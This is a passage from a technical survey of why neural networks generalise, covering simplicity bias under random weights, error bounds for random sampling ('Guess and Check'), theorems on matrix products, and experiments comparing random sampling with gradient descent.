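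The common functions were also simple. One measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. No algorithm can compute it in general, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by exploiting repeated patterns. They wrote each function as a string of its 128 answers. A string of 128 zeros compresses well, unlike a record of 128 coin tosses. Every high-probability function had low complexity on this measure, and other measures gave similar results.

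There is a general reason why probable functions tend to be simple. Imagine a list of all the functions, ordered from most to least probable. A function with probability P cannot be further down the list than position 1/P, because the functions above it are at least as probable and all the probabilities add up to one. We can therefore pick it out by describing the architecture and the prior, which takes little space, and then giving its position, which takes at most about log₂(1/P) binary digits. A probable function must have a short description. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a bound of this kind,

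P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the approximate complexity of the function f, and a and b depend on the architecture and prior but not on f.

The bound does not prove that a network favours simple functions, and its discoverers do not claim that it does. It would still hold if every function had the same tiny probability. It implies that probable functions are simple, but it also allows some simple functions to be improbable. For example, the single unit never computes whether its two inputs are equal, although that function has a short description. Evidence that real architectures favour simple functions therefore has to come from sampling. Besides the seven-input network, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and again found that more probable labellings were simpler.

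### Weakening the bias

We could test whether this bias matters for generalisation by varying it, but that is difficult with ReLU networks, whose bias hardly changes with the size of the random weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, instead used tanh units, which squash each sum smoothly into the range from −1 to 1. When the standard deviation of the weights, σ_w, is large, a deep tanh network enters what physicists call a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs.

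Ten-layer networks with σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8 were trained on 64 of the 128 inputs in the same seven-input problem, using a variant of SGD, until they made no errors. They were then tested on the other 64. For simple targets, the network with σ_w = 8 generalised significantly worse than the one with σ_w = 1. For very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked uniformly among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

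Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the network with σ_w = 8 gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. Its results were poor because complex functions far outnumber simple ones. There are roughly 2ᴷ functions of complexity K. If each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel, and a random draw is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The network with σ_w = 1 comes close to this. If each function's probability is instead proportional to 2^(−K/2), each simple function is still far more likely than each complex one, but functions of complexity 100 are together about a trillion times as likely as functions of complexity 20. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), derives the extreme case, the fully chaotic limit, where every function is equally likely.

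The comparison is weakened because the random weights that define the prior are also the weights from which SGD starts, so changing σ_w changes both. In linear models with squared weights, larger initial weights are enough to change which solution gradient descent selects. Mingard and colleagues partly address this by multiplying the prior for each function by an estimate of how likely a function of that kind is to fit the training data. This calculation uses no gradients, and it accurately predicted how often SGD found functions of different kinds.

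The choice of nonlinearity seems to matter as much as the size of the weights. Pakman and colleagues cite *Neural Redshift*, a 2024 paper by Teney and colleagues, as evidence that the overwhelming majority of random weight settings in a given architecture compute functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, *Neural Redshift* attributes the bias towards simple functions to ReLU units. On this account, low complexity comes from popular design choices, and an engineer could build a network biased towards a different level of complexity.

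### A bound from the probability of the target

If a random draw of the weights computes the target function with probability p, we can bound the error of Guess and Check without knowing anything else about the network. Two 2024 papers, one by Berchenko and one by Buzaglo and colleagues, developed this argument. The argument assumes noiseless labels and training examples drawn independently from the same source as the test examples. We call a function bad if its error on new examples is greater than ε.

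1. A bad function fits all n training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn).
2. Averaged over possible training sets, the bad functions that fit therefore have a total prior probability below e^(−εn).
3. The target always fits, so the functions that fit have a total prior probability of at least p.
4. Guess and Check picks among the functions that fit in proportion to their prior probability, so it returns a bad one with probability at most e^(−εn)/p.

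Setting this last quantity equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)) / n

For p = 2⁻²⁰, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the sum is 13.9 + 3.0 = 16.9, and the error is at most about 1.7%. The classical bound for a learner that chooses from a fixed list of functions has the same form, with the length of the list in place of 1/p. Pakman and colleagues explain that Guess and Check reaches the target after 1/p draws on average, so it behaves as though it were choosing from a list of about 1/p functions.

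| Probability of the target | Error bound, 1,000 examples | Error bound, 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻²⁰ | 1.7% | 0.03% |
| 2⁻²⁰⁰ | 14.2% | 0.3% |
| 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰ | none | 2.8% |
| 2⁻⁷²⁰⁰ | none | 10% |

The number of weights does not appear in the formula. Adding weights can still change p, but it need not make it fall sharply, because a large network can often compute the same function as a small one while many of its weights take any value. According to *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025), Buzaglo and colleagues showed that when networks have weights limited to a set of values and are fitted to labels from another network, the number of examples a random fitting solution needs to generalise does not depend explicitly on the number of weights.

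We can apply the bound roughly to the seven-input networks by treating the 64 training inputs as independent draws. With σ_w = 1, the prior is very close to the ReLU one, so the most common function has a p of about 1/89 and the error bound is 12%. With σ_w = 8, the simplest functions have a p of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and the bound is 53%, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing.

Valle Pérez and colleagues use a related bound for yes-or-no labels that replaces p with P, the probability that one draw fits the training data:

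−ln(1 − error) ≤ (ln(1/P) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1)

Here the error is the average over all fitting draws. If P is 2⁻²⁰, with n and δ as before, the bound is 2.4%. If the labels are 1,000 coin tosses, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings and their probabilities add up to one, so P is typically about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less. The bound is then about 50% or more, as it should be for labels that nobody can predict. The formula works for both true and random labels because P depends on the labels.

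### How large the probability is in real networks

The bound is useful only if p is large enough, but p can still be very small because the bound depends on its logarithm. To guarantee an error of at most 10% from the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, p has to be at least about 2⁻⁷²⁰⁰. Inception's CIFAR-10 version has over 1.6 million weights. If computing the target required every weight to have the correct sign, p would be less than 2⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, and the bound would be useless. The guarantee therefore requires that nearly all of the freedom in choosing the weights makes no difference to the function the network computes.

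Nobody can measure probabilities like these by counting draws, so Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P indirectly. They used the fact that the outputs of a very wide random network approximately follow a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions with known formulas. They report that their error bounds for convolutional and fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, were fairly tight and followed the true error well. The estimates depend on the Gaussian process approximation, and applying the bounds to trained networks also requires assuming that SGD samples nearly uniformly from the solutions that fit the data.

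Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the probability of sampling a trained network at random, but this does not directly give the p that the bound requires. Pakman and colleagues note that the paper concerns the volume of regions with low training error, whereas the volume hypothesis is about how much of the fitting region also has low error on new data. A trained network may also differ from the target on many inputs, so its probability can be much larger or smaller than p.

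Guess and Check could generalise well on a task and still be impossible to run in practice, because a probability large enough for the bound can be far too small for a random search. With p = 2⁻⁷²⁰⁰, reaching the target itself would take about 2⁷²⁰⁰ draws.

### Wide products: no better than chance

Alexander and colleagues prove that Guess and Check can fail where gradient descent succeeds. They study matrix factorisation, in which gradient descent started from small weights tends to find low-rank matrices. The task is again to recover a low-rank matrix, W*, from n measurements. The network is a product of d weight matrices, where d is the depth, possibly with a nonlinearity between consecutive matrices. The width k, which is the size of the inner matrices, is always large enough not to limit the rank. They test generalisation only on measurements at right angles to all the training ones.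 The training data do not constrain the values of these measurements at all.

Their first theorem shows that as the width k grows at a fixed depth, the probability that a draw fitting the training data generalises well approaches the probability for a draw made without looking at the data. For a Gaussian prior, the two probabilities differ by at most a constant divided by √k.

For example, a 2 × 2 product at width 1, which is narrower than the theorem allows, is a column times a row and so has rank one. If the top row is (1, 2) and the bottom left entry is 3, the bottom right entry has to be 6. As the width grows, each entry becomes a sum of more random terms, and the four entries approach independent Gaussian variables. In that limit, knowing three of them gives no information about the fourth. The same is true of any measurements at right angles to one another, so fitting the training measurements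 gives no information about the rest. The chaotic tanh network fails for a similar reason, because in its limit the seen answers also give no information about the unseen ones.

The theorem assumes a prior that draws every weight independently from a symmetric distribution centred on zero, scaled so that the product keeps its size as the width grows. It also assumes an anti-symmetric nonlinearity, meaning that reversing the sign of its input reverses the sign of its output. This condition allows tanh, sine and purely linear networks, but not ReLU. The training-loss threshold must stay fixed as the width grows, so the theorem does not rule out that, at each width, a strict enough threshold would give good generalisation. Alexander and colleagues rule this out only under stronger assumptions.

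To compare this with gradient descent, Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem about linear products of two matrices. By this theorem, if the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix (the restricted isometry property), gradient descent with small steps comes close to W* with a probability that approaches one as the width grows. They believe this is the first proven case in which Guess and Check is worse than gradient descent.

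The proven advantage belongs to gradient descent combined with extremely small starting weights, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the gradient. The gradient-descent theorem requires the variance of the starting weights to shrink with the width k at least as fast as k^(−13.5), which is on the order of 10⁻²⁷ at width 100. The prior for Guess and Check keeps a fixed scale, apart from the usual adjustment for width.

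The proof also does not show that every wide network needs gradient descent. Each column of the product is the network's output for an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Such inputs are at right angles to one another, and a wide random network with an anti-symmetric nonlinearity gives them unrelated outputs. Two similar photographs are far from right angles, so their outputs remain correlated however wide the network is. Mingard and colleagues note that the Gaussian processes that describe infinitely wide networks can reach small errors on CIFAR-10.

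### Deep products: close to perfect recovery

The second theorem of Alexander and colleagues fixes the width and increases the depth d, and its result is the opposite of the first theorem's. The probability that a fitting draw has a large error on the held-out measurements is at most a constant divided by d. An error is large if it exceeds a fixed multiple of the training-loss threshold, so a stricter threshold also guarantees more accurate recovery.

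The proof relies on the fact that a long product of random matrices stretches some directions much more than others. Suppose each extra matrix multiplies the ratio between the largest and second-largest singular values by 1.5, on average. The ratio is about 58 after 10 matrices and about 3,300 after 20, so the largest singular value dominates and the product is close to rank one. Under the restricted isometry property, a matrix that is close to rank one and fits the measurements of a rank-one W* must be close to W* itself. Gaussian matrices are equally likely to point in any direction, so the chance that the product is close to W* does not shrink to zero as depth increases. Draws that fit the measurements but are not close to rank one therefore become a small minority of those that fit.

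This theorem needs stronger assumptions than the one about width. The network must be linear, the measurements must satisfy the restricted isometry property, and W* must have norm one and rank exactly one. Deep random products favour rank one, so the prior favours this target. The theorem does not cover a target of rank two, which a very deep product almost never comes close to.

The two theorems also use different priors. For the depth theorem, Alexander and colleagues rescale each draw so that the whole product has norm one, which prevents it from growing or shrinking as they add matrices. The width theorem has no such rescaling. The unspecified constants depend on the depth in the width theorem and on the width in the depth theorem. We therefore cannot combine the theorems to predict what happens in a product that is, say, 1,000 wide and 100 deep.

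A small experiment is consistent with both theorems. Alexander and colleagues used 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 15 measurements, which is fewer than the 25 entries but more than the nine numbers needed to specify a rank-one matrix of this size. They ran eight trials for each setting.

- With two matrices and increasing width, Guess and Check got worse until it matched a single draw that ignored the training data. Gradient descent did well at every width in the linear and tanh networks. It did less well with Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with zero.
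- With the width fixed at five and the rescaled prior, Guess and Check improved as depth increased to ten, and its error approached that of gradient descent. They did not go deeper, because gradient descent became too slow.

They also tried ordinary ReLU units, but these set so many matrix entries to zero that Guess and Check needed too many draws to find a fit.

### Counting dimensions

Yoshida and colleagues prove a result more favourable to random fitting solutions, whose error is exactly zero given enough training examples. They use a teacher-student setting, in which one network, the teacher, generates the labels and another, the student, learns from them. They assume that the student can copy the teacher exactly. Let D be the number of weights in the student, and T the dimension of the set of weight settings that copy the teacher, which is roughly the number of weights that can vary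 freely without spoiling the copy. Then D − T + 1 examples are enough for zero error.

The proof treats each training example as an equation that the weights must satisfy. Among the weight settings that do not copy the teacher, each new example typically removes one dimension, just as one equation reduces a solid to a surface. Settings that copy the teacher satisfy every equation, so their dimension stays at T. After D − T + 1 examples, the settings that fit the data without copying the teacher have a lower dimension than those that copy it. They may still exist, but a random draw from all the settings that fit the data picks one with probability zero, just as a random point in a square almost never lies on a given line.

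Suppose a teacher with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output trains a student that has 1,000 hidden units and 12,001 weights. The student can copy the teacher with 5 of its hidden units and give the other 995 an output weight of zero. The 11 incoming weights of each unused unit can then take any value, so T is at least 10,945. This means 1,057 examples are enough, less than a tenth of the number of weights. This number still rises with the student's width, because every unused unit needs an output weight of zero.

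Yoshida and colleagues also consider deep linear networks, where the number of examples required does not depend on the student's size. This case is less informative than it seems, because every solution that fits that many examples computes the correct function, however we find it. A linear function of 10 inputs has 11 coefficients, including its constant term, so 11 examples normally determine it completely. Their theorem requires 62 examples for a linear teacher of the same shape.

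The result for nonlinear networks is more substantial, but it requires noiseless labels, a perfect fit and an analytic nonlinearity. Analyticity is a strong form of smoothness that tanh has and ReLU lacks. Real sampling methods allow a small training loss, so Yoshida and colleagues add a version for weights within a distance ε of a perfect fit. Such weights have a small error except with a probability proportional to ε, but the constant of proportionality could be large. If the bad solutions form a surface a million times as extensive as the good ones, ε must be below about one in a million before the difference in dimension matters.

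### When the prior does not suit the target

The volume hypothesis can seem to restate good generalisation rather than explain it. Saying that training finds good solutions because most solutions that fit the data are good doesn't explain why most of them are good. Valle Pérez and colleagues make this complaint about an earlier argument that good solutions have larger basins, the regions of weight space from which training leads to them, because it doesn't explain why the basins differ so much in size. Pakman and colleagues go further and call volume, as a basic explanation, "either tautological or ill-defined".

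The single-unit network illustrates the second half of that criticism. Its architecture, prior and three training examples give "always yes" 71% of the volume. Good solutions therefore fill 71% of the volume if the true answer for (−1, −1) is "yes", and 29% if it is "no". The network and training data are the same in both cases, so they don't determine which solutions are good.

Pakman and colleagues therefore treat the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias, which we can define and measure without using test results. This is an improvement, but simplicity bias has a similar limitation, because it helps only when the target is simple. In the experiments of Mingard and colleagues, the network with the strongest bias did well on simple targets and badly on complex ones. Its advantage over a uniform guess disappears when averaged over all possible targets, as the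 no-free-lunch theorems require.

The counting bound depends on the target function's probability, not on its simplicity. If we designed a prior that gave some random-looking function a probability of 2⁻²⁰, Guess and Check would learn that function from 1,000 examples with the same guarantee of 1.7%. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the corresponding point about classical learning theory: a small class of only complicated functions has the same guarantees as an equally small class of simple ones. The guarantees require the set of possible functions to be small enough, fixed in advance, and to include the true one.

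Sampling supports the claim that simple functions have a high probability under random weights, at least for small networks and for some larger ones on small sets of inputs. The explanation also assumes that the target functions match this bias, just as the small-norm explanation does for linear models. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same assumption behind modern generalisation bounds based on compressibility. Those bounds are tight only if some network that fits the data is compressible, which depends on the data.

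There are reasons to expect the networks' bias to match image data. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss Batterman and Woodward's argument that natural images have specific statistical regularities which deep networks are well suited to exploit. They also cite a 2025 finding by Teney and colleagues that the bias of ReLU networks is near-optimal for image classification but unsuitable for some other tasks, including learning from tabular data.

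A simple solution can also do well on the test set but fail under other conditions. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that difficult problems, such as those that took evolution millions of years to solve, are unlikely to have trivial solutions. A very simple function that fits the data on such a problem probably relies on a superficial feature of the examples, which may not predict the answer under new conditions. The paper therefore proposes a preference against simple solutions to such problems, using a deliberately small network to detect the easy patterns and steering the main network away from them.

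## Experiments that replace gradient descent with random sampling

Guess and Check is slow, but it works on a real network if the training set is small enough. Coin-toss guesses fit 16 yes-or-no labels once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 labels about once in four billion. Researchers can therefore draw random networks until they have hundreds that fit a few images, and compare them with networks of the same architecture trained on the same images with SGD.

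### Fitting a few images without gradients

The volume hypothesis is that solutions that generalise well fill most of the space of solutions that fit the training data. It comes from an experiment in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) that replaced gradient descent with random sampling. The experiment used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, and training sets of 2 to 32 images from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10. A method called Guess and Check repeatedly drew all the weights uniformly between −1 and 1 until the network classified every training image correctly. Chiang and colleagues note that the network can also fit the training images perfectly and misclassify 10,000 test images, so solutions that generalise badly do exist.

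The randomly drawn networks scored about as well as those trained with SGD, and much better than linear models. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the optimiser.

This conclusion depends on how Chiang and colleagues compared the networks. As with a linear classifier, scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits the data lowers its logistic loss without changing any predicted label, so raw loss is not a valid way to rank such networks. They therefore rescaled each layer to a standard norm before computing the loss, sorted the networks into bins by this normalised loss, and compared the two methods within each bin.

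In the slides for a talk on the work, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that SGD would do much better without the bins, because most of the networks that Guess and Check finds have a higher normalised loss. They also found that networks with a lower normalised loss did better on the test set, even among those with no training errors. SGD may therefore help by reaching low-loss networks that random draws seldom find, and a comparison within bins doesn't measure that contribution. The experiment supports the narrower claim that networks with the same normalised loss generalise about equally well however we find them.

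For larger training sets, Chiang and colleagues replaced Guess and Check with two faster methods that also use no gradients, both described in their conference slides. Pattern Search moves a randomly chosen weight by a set step, and shortens the step when no such move helps. Random Greedy Search adds random noise to the weights and keeps the change if the loss falls. Test accuracy was again similar to SGD's.

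Chiang and colleagues concede that these runs do not directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods use the loss to determine each step, so they do not sample evenly from the networks that fit the training data, and they may have biases of their own. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima* (2025) that another family of gradient-free methods tends towards flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

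### The effect of the starting weights

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the near-tie to how SGD had been initialised. In their main experiment, they used eight zeros and eight sevens from MNIST as training images and tested on the 2,008 test images of those digits. They used SGD and random sampling to collect 2,000 LeNets each that fitted all 16 training images. SGD ran for 60 epochs in batches of two, without weight decay or data augmentation.

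With starting weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' experiments, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on the test set and random sampling (Guess and Check) averaged 82.8%. With a standard starting distribution, SGD rose to 96.3%, while Guess and Check stayed about the same.

The standard distribution, Kaiming initialisation, gives smaller weights to units with more inputs, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. The usual formula sets the variance of each weight to 2 divided by the number of inputs. Weights between −1 and 1 are far larger than this in most layers of LeNet, where a unit can have 256 inputs, and the excess multiplies with each layer. The full-size LeNet's outputs therefore start roughly a thousand times larger with these weights than with the usual Kaiming formula.

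Large outputs stop SGD early because the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to an example's output shrinks roughly as e⁻ᵐ, where m is again the output times the correct label. When m is 20, this gradient is only about two billionths. In a network with very large outputs, m tends to be large as soon as an image is classified correctly, so the gradient almost vanishes once the network classifies every training image correctly, even though the boundary between the classes may still lie close to some of them. With smaller weights, m is still modest at that point, and SGD keeps moving the boundary away from the images for the rest of the run.

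Guess and Check does not depend on the size of the weights, because rescaling a layer does not change the predicted labels. The original experiment therefore compared random sampling with SGD that had practically stopped.

Peleg and Hein tested this explanation on well-started SGD after one epoch, when its normalised losses were similar to those of the sampled networks. SGD still did better on average at equal loss, so the narrower claim about bins does not hold in this setting either.

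They also started SGD from 500 networks found by Guess and Check, with weights on the Kaiming scale. These networks made no training errors, but their loss was above zero, so SGD could still change them. SGD raised their average test accuracy from 82.5% to 95%. For this task, then, networks that generalise as well as SGD's are only a small part of those that fit the training data, and SGD reaches them even when it starts from a typical network that fits the data.

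SGD's 13.5-point advantage over random sampling came mostly from changing the scale of the starting weights, which added 12.7 points. When SGD started from weights between −1 and 1, it beat random sampling by only 0.8 points. The scale of the starting weights also determined which solution training reached in the linear models with squared weights.

### Width helps SGD, and depth hurts both

Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network, using LeNets, fully connected networks and small ResNets. They attribute an effect to the architecture if it appears with both SGD and Guess and Check, and to the optimiser if it appears only with SGD.

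Making the network wider improved SGD in every case but had almost no effect on Guess and Check. The MNIST LeNets ranged from 269 weights to 43,746, and even the smallest could fit any labelling of the 32 training images. The probability that a random network fitted the training set also stayed the same. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD, which found solutions with a larger margin as the network got wider.

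Adding layers made Guess and Check worse throughout, and made SGD worse or no better. Random deep networks were less likely to fit the training set. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, and stress that it may not hold for larger training sets, on which deep networks often do very well.

Neither result contradicts the theorems of Alexander and colleagues, because those theorems cover matrix products, not ReLU networks that classify images. They show that sampling fails for very wide products and succeeds for very deep ones.

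Chiang and colleagues reported that width improves Guess and Check too. Peleg and Hein reproduced that result and attributed it to the normalisation, which divides a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). A layer's norm can grow with width even when the function does not change. For example, a layer that passes its inputs on unchanged has a norm of 5 with 25 units and 10 with 100 units. The same bin therefore holds different kinds of networks at different widths.

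Peleg and Hein instead normalised by the largest rate at which the output changes with the input, measured on the training and test images. Within a fixed bin, Guess and Check then got worse as the networks got wider. Because the choice of normalisation can reverse the finding, they base their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which doesn't require normalisation.

### Why direct sampling cannot reach realistic scale

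All of this evidence comes from two-class problems with very few images. Larger training sets require more random draws. Suppose we have drawn many random networks and kept those that fit the first n examples. When we add another example, we can keep only the networks that also label it correctly. On average, the share we keep equals the test accuracy of Guess and Check after n examples. Each extra example therefore multiplies the expected number of draws needed to find a network that fits by about 1/accuracy, and by more if the example is unusually hard.

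At 82.8% accuracy, adding ten examples makes the search six to seven times as long. Each added example lengthens the search less when accuracy is higher, which is why Peleg and Hein could extend the test on zeros and sevens to 128 images. A function that guessed each label by coin toss would fit all 128 labels with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

Random sampling would need too many draws to fit an ordinary training set even if the networks it found were very accurate. Suppose that random networks fitting the examples so far classified the next one correctly 99% of the time, starting with the first example. Fitting the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 would then take about 10²¹⁸ draws. At 99.9% it would take about 5 × 10²¹ draws, or about 160,000 years at a billion draws per second. Some gradient-free methods are faster, including the evolution strategies that researchers have applied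 to language models, but like Pattern Search they do not sample the fitting networks evenly.

### Measuring volume by simulation

We can avoid this problem by estimating how much of weight space each kind of solution fills without sampling from it directly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this with methods from physics in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. They treat each weight as a particle on a line and explore weight space with molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of many particles in small time steps. They then estimate the entropy of each combination of training loss and test performance. Entropy here is the logarithm of the volume, so a difference of 50 means one region is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, times as large as another.

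Yang and colleagues studied networks with up to a million weights. In many of their models, the most common test performance among networks with low training loss was similar to or better than that of carefully tuned SGD. In the version published in 2026, they report that typical networks generally did better than those trained with SGD and similar methods, which they call the high-entropy advantage. If this advantage holds widely, SGD is not needed to explain good generalisation and may even reduce accuracy somewhat.

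The advantage was larger in narrow networks, and Pakman and colleagues point out that in one example it disappeared once the network was wide enough. This matches Peleg and Hein's finding that width improves SGD but doesn't affect sampling. It also makes the result less relevant in practice, because engineers usually use wide networks.

Part of the disagreement with Peleg and Hein may come from different definitions of fitting the training data. Peleg and Hein's version of Guess and Check accepts any network with no training errors, even if its decision boundary passes very close to a training image. Yang and colleagues studied networks with low training loss, which is a stricter condition. Chiang and colleagues found a link between normalised loss and test accuracy, so a typical low-loss network could match SGD's test accuracy while a typical zero-error network falls well short of it.

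Earlier work on a toy problem also supported the volume hypothesis. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), Ge Zhang trained a small fully connected network to separate points on a spiral. Among networks with zero training error, the most common had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with depth. Peleg and Hein found that depth had the opposite effect on images, so its effect seems to vary with the task.

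Later studies applied the same simulations to grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it starts to generalise. According to *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025), gradient-based optimisers can trap such networks in solutions that generalise badly, and the high-entropy advantage is larger for grokking than in the earlier experiments. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares two groups of networks that had equal test scores on a modular arithmetic task, which involves remainders after division, before they memorised some new noisy data. Afterwards, typical networks from the simulation kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, dropped to about 75%.

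### The Wang-Landau method

Pakman and colleagues suggest that Peleg and Hein disagree with Yang and colleagues because they used different amounts of data. Peleg and Hein used at most a few dozen images in their main experiments, while Yang and colleagues used much larger training sets. Pakman and colleagues therefore tested intermediate sizes, with 30, 300 and 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures.

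Their networks have binary weights, each either −1 or +1, so that volume becomes a matter of counting. The base model has one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. The number of possible settings has almost 23,000 digits. Pakman and colleagues want to know how many of these settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. The Wang-Landau method, which physicists developed in 2001 to count the states of a system at each energy, estimates these numbers up to a common factor:

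1. Set the estimated count, g, to 1 for every combination of training and test accuracy. Choose a factor f, initially e, or about 2.718.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (three to nine, in these experiments) and compute the new training and test accuracy.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, return to the old weights.
4. Multiply g for the current combination by f, and record a visit to it.
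5. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root, clear the record of visits and continue. Stop when f is very close to 1.

To see why this works, suppose there are only two combinations, and the first has a thousand times as many settings as the second. An ordinary random walk would visit the first a thousand times as often. In the Wang-Landau method, each visit raises the estimate for that combination and makes the walk less likely to return. Visits even out only when the first estimate is a thousand times the second, which is the true ratio. Shrinking f then makes the estimates more precise.

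Pakman and colleagues ran several walks, each on its own graphics processor and covering part of the range of accuracies. The walks sometimes exchanged networks. They included only networks with at most five training errors and test accuracies within a ten-point band, chosen by trial to contain the peak in the number of networks. Among networks with no training errors, the count fell so steeply on either side of the peak that a random draw would almost certainly land near it. The peak therefore gives the accuracy of Guess and Check without running it. With 600 MNIST images, the last 300 alone would have multiplied the number of draws Guess and Check needed by more than 10³⁷.

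### Does more data close the gap?

For comparison, Pakman and colleagues trained the same binary networks with gradients, using Adam and a method designed for binary weights. They used the full training set at each step in some runs and small batches in others. The table gives the test accuracies for the base model. The last two columns give the error rate of random sampling divided by that of each gradient method.

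| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Full-batch descent | SGD | Error ratio, full-batch | Error ratio, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
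| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% | 1.4 | 1.3 |

On MNIST, the gap between sampling and full-batch descent shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5. Pakman and colleagues also tested a deeper and a wider model. The gap shrank for every combination of model, dataset and gradient method as the number of images rose from 30 to 600. The researchers conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

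A shrinking gap in percentage points is weak evidence for this, because the gap can shrink while the ratio of the two methods' errors stays the same. If one method's error falls from 40% to 20% while the other's falls from 20% to 10%, the gap halves, but the first method still makes twice as many errors. On MNIST, the ratio of sampling's errors to those of full-batch descent rose from 1.7 to 2.2 as the data grew. It also rose for the deeper and wider models. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell for all three models, which agrees with the proposed reconciliation.

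The comparison with SGD supports the reconciliation better, but less clearly than it seems to. The error ratio fell on Fashion-MNIST for every model. On MNIST it fell for the base model, rose from about 1.6 to 1.8 for the wider one and hardly changed for the deeper one. The base model's ratio fell on MNIST partly because SGD did poorly with 600 images, scoring nearly seven points below full-batch descent. All the gradient runs used the same learning rate, and Peleg and Hein's experiment shows that an unsuitable setting can easily make random sampling look competitive.

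For every model on both datasets, both gradient methods did better with 300 training images than sampling did with 600. So at this scale, doubling the training set does not make up for choosing a typical fitting network instead of one found by gradient descent.

Pakman and colleagues also found that the peak narrowed as the training set grew, so networks that fit the training data differed less in test accuracy. This makes the accuracy of a randomly drawn network more predictable, but gradient descent may still end at an atypical one. For the base model with 300 MNIST images, they estimated the number of fitting networks only at test accuracies between about 62% and 72%, while full-batch gradient descent reached 83.2%. The rarity of fitting networks that accurate has therefore not been measured. Such networks could become rarer even as the gap between their accuracy and the typical accuracy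 narrows.

### What binary weights and 600 images leave open

With 600 training images, random sampling was still 5 to 14 points behind gradient training, depending on the model and dataset. The full MNIST training set has 60,000 images. The gap might close well before that size or settle at some smaller value, and three training-set sizes are too few to show which. Testing larger sets with the same method would be slow, since the longest run, for the wider model with 600 MNIST images, took 645 hours, or almost four weeks.

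Binary networks also have no adjustable weight size, because every weight is −1 or +1. Peleg and Hein could change SGD's accuracy by more than 12 points by changing the size of the starting weights. Gradient training of binary networks also needs a special procedure, so its bias may differ from that of ordinary gradient descent. Greater width slightly improved sampling in most of Pakman and colleagues' binary networks, but hardly changed it in Peleg and Hein's ordinary ones. Pakman and colleagues present their work as a way to isolate geometric effects, and do not claim to model large-scale training.

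Recent theory covers continuous weights, though it does not settle the question at this scale. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width W and depth D with weights drawn uniformly from a bounded range, and keep only draws that fit the training data. They assume that a smaller network, of width w and depth d, closely approximates the true function. As in the theory for networks with discrete weights, the many ways of copying the smaller network give good solutions a substantial volume. With continuous weights, the proof also needs the copies to tolerate small changes to every weight. With n examples, the error is at most on the order of

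w × d × W × D / n

up to logarithmic terms and a factor that grows with the number of inputs and outputs. The error therefore depends partly on the size of the smallest network that explains the data, and a version of the result holds even when some of the training labels are wrong.

For a network of width 128 and depth 3 that contains a good network of width 20 and depth 2, the product in the numerator is 15,360. With 600 images, the bound on the error is far above 100%, even without the factor for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The bound becomes informative only with far more data.

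## Experiments in which gradient descent reaches a badly generalising solution

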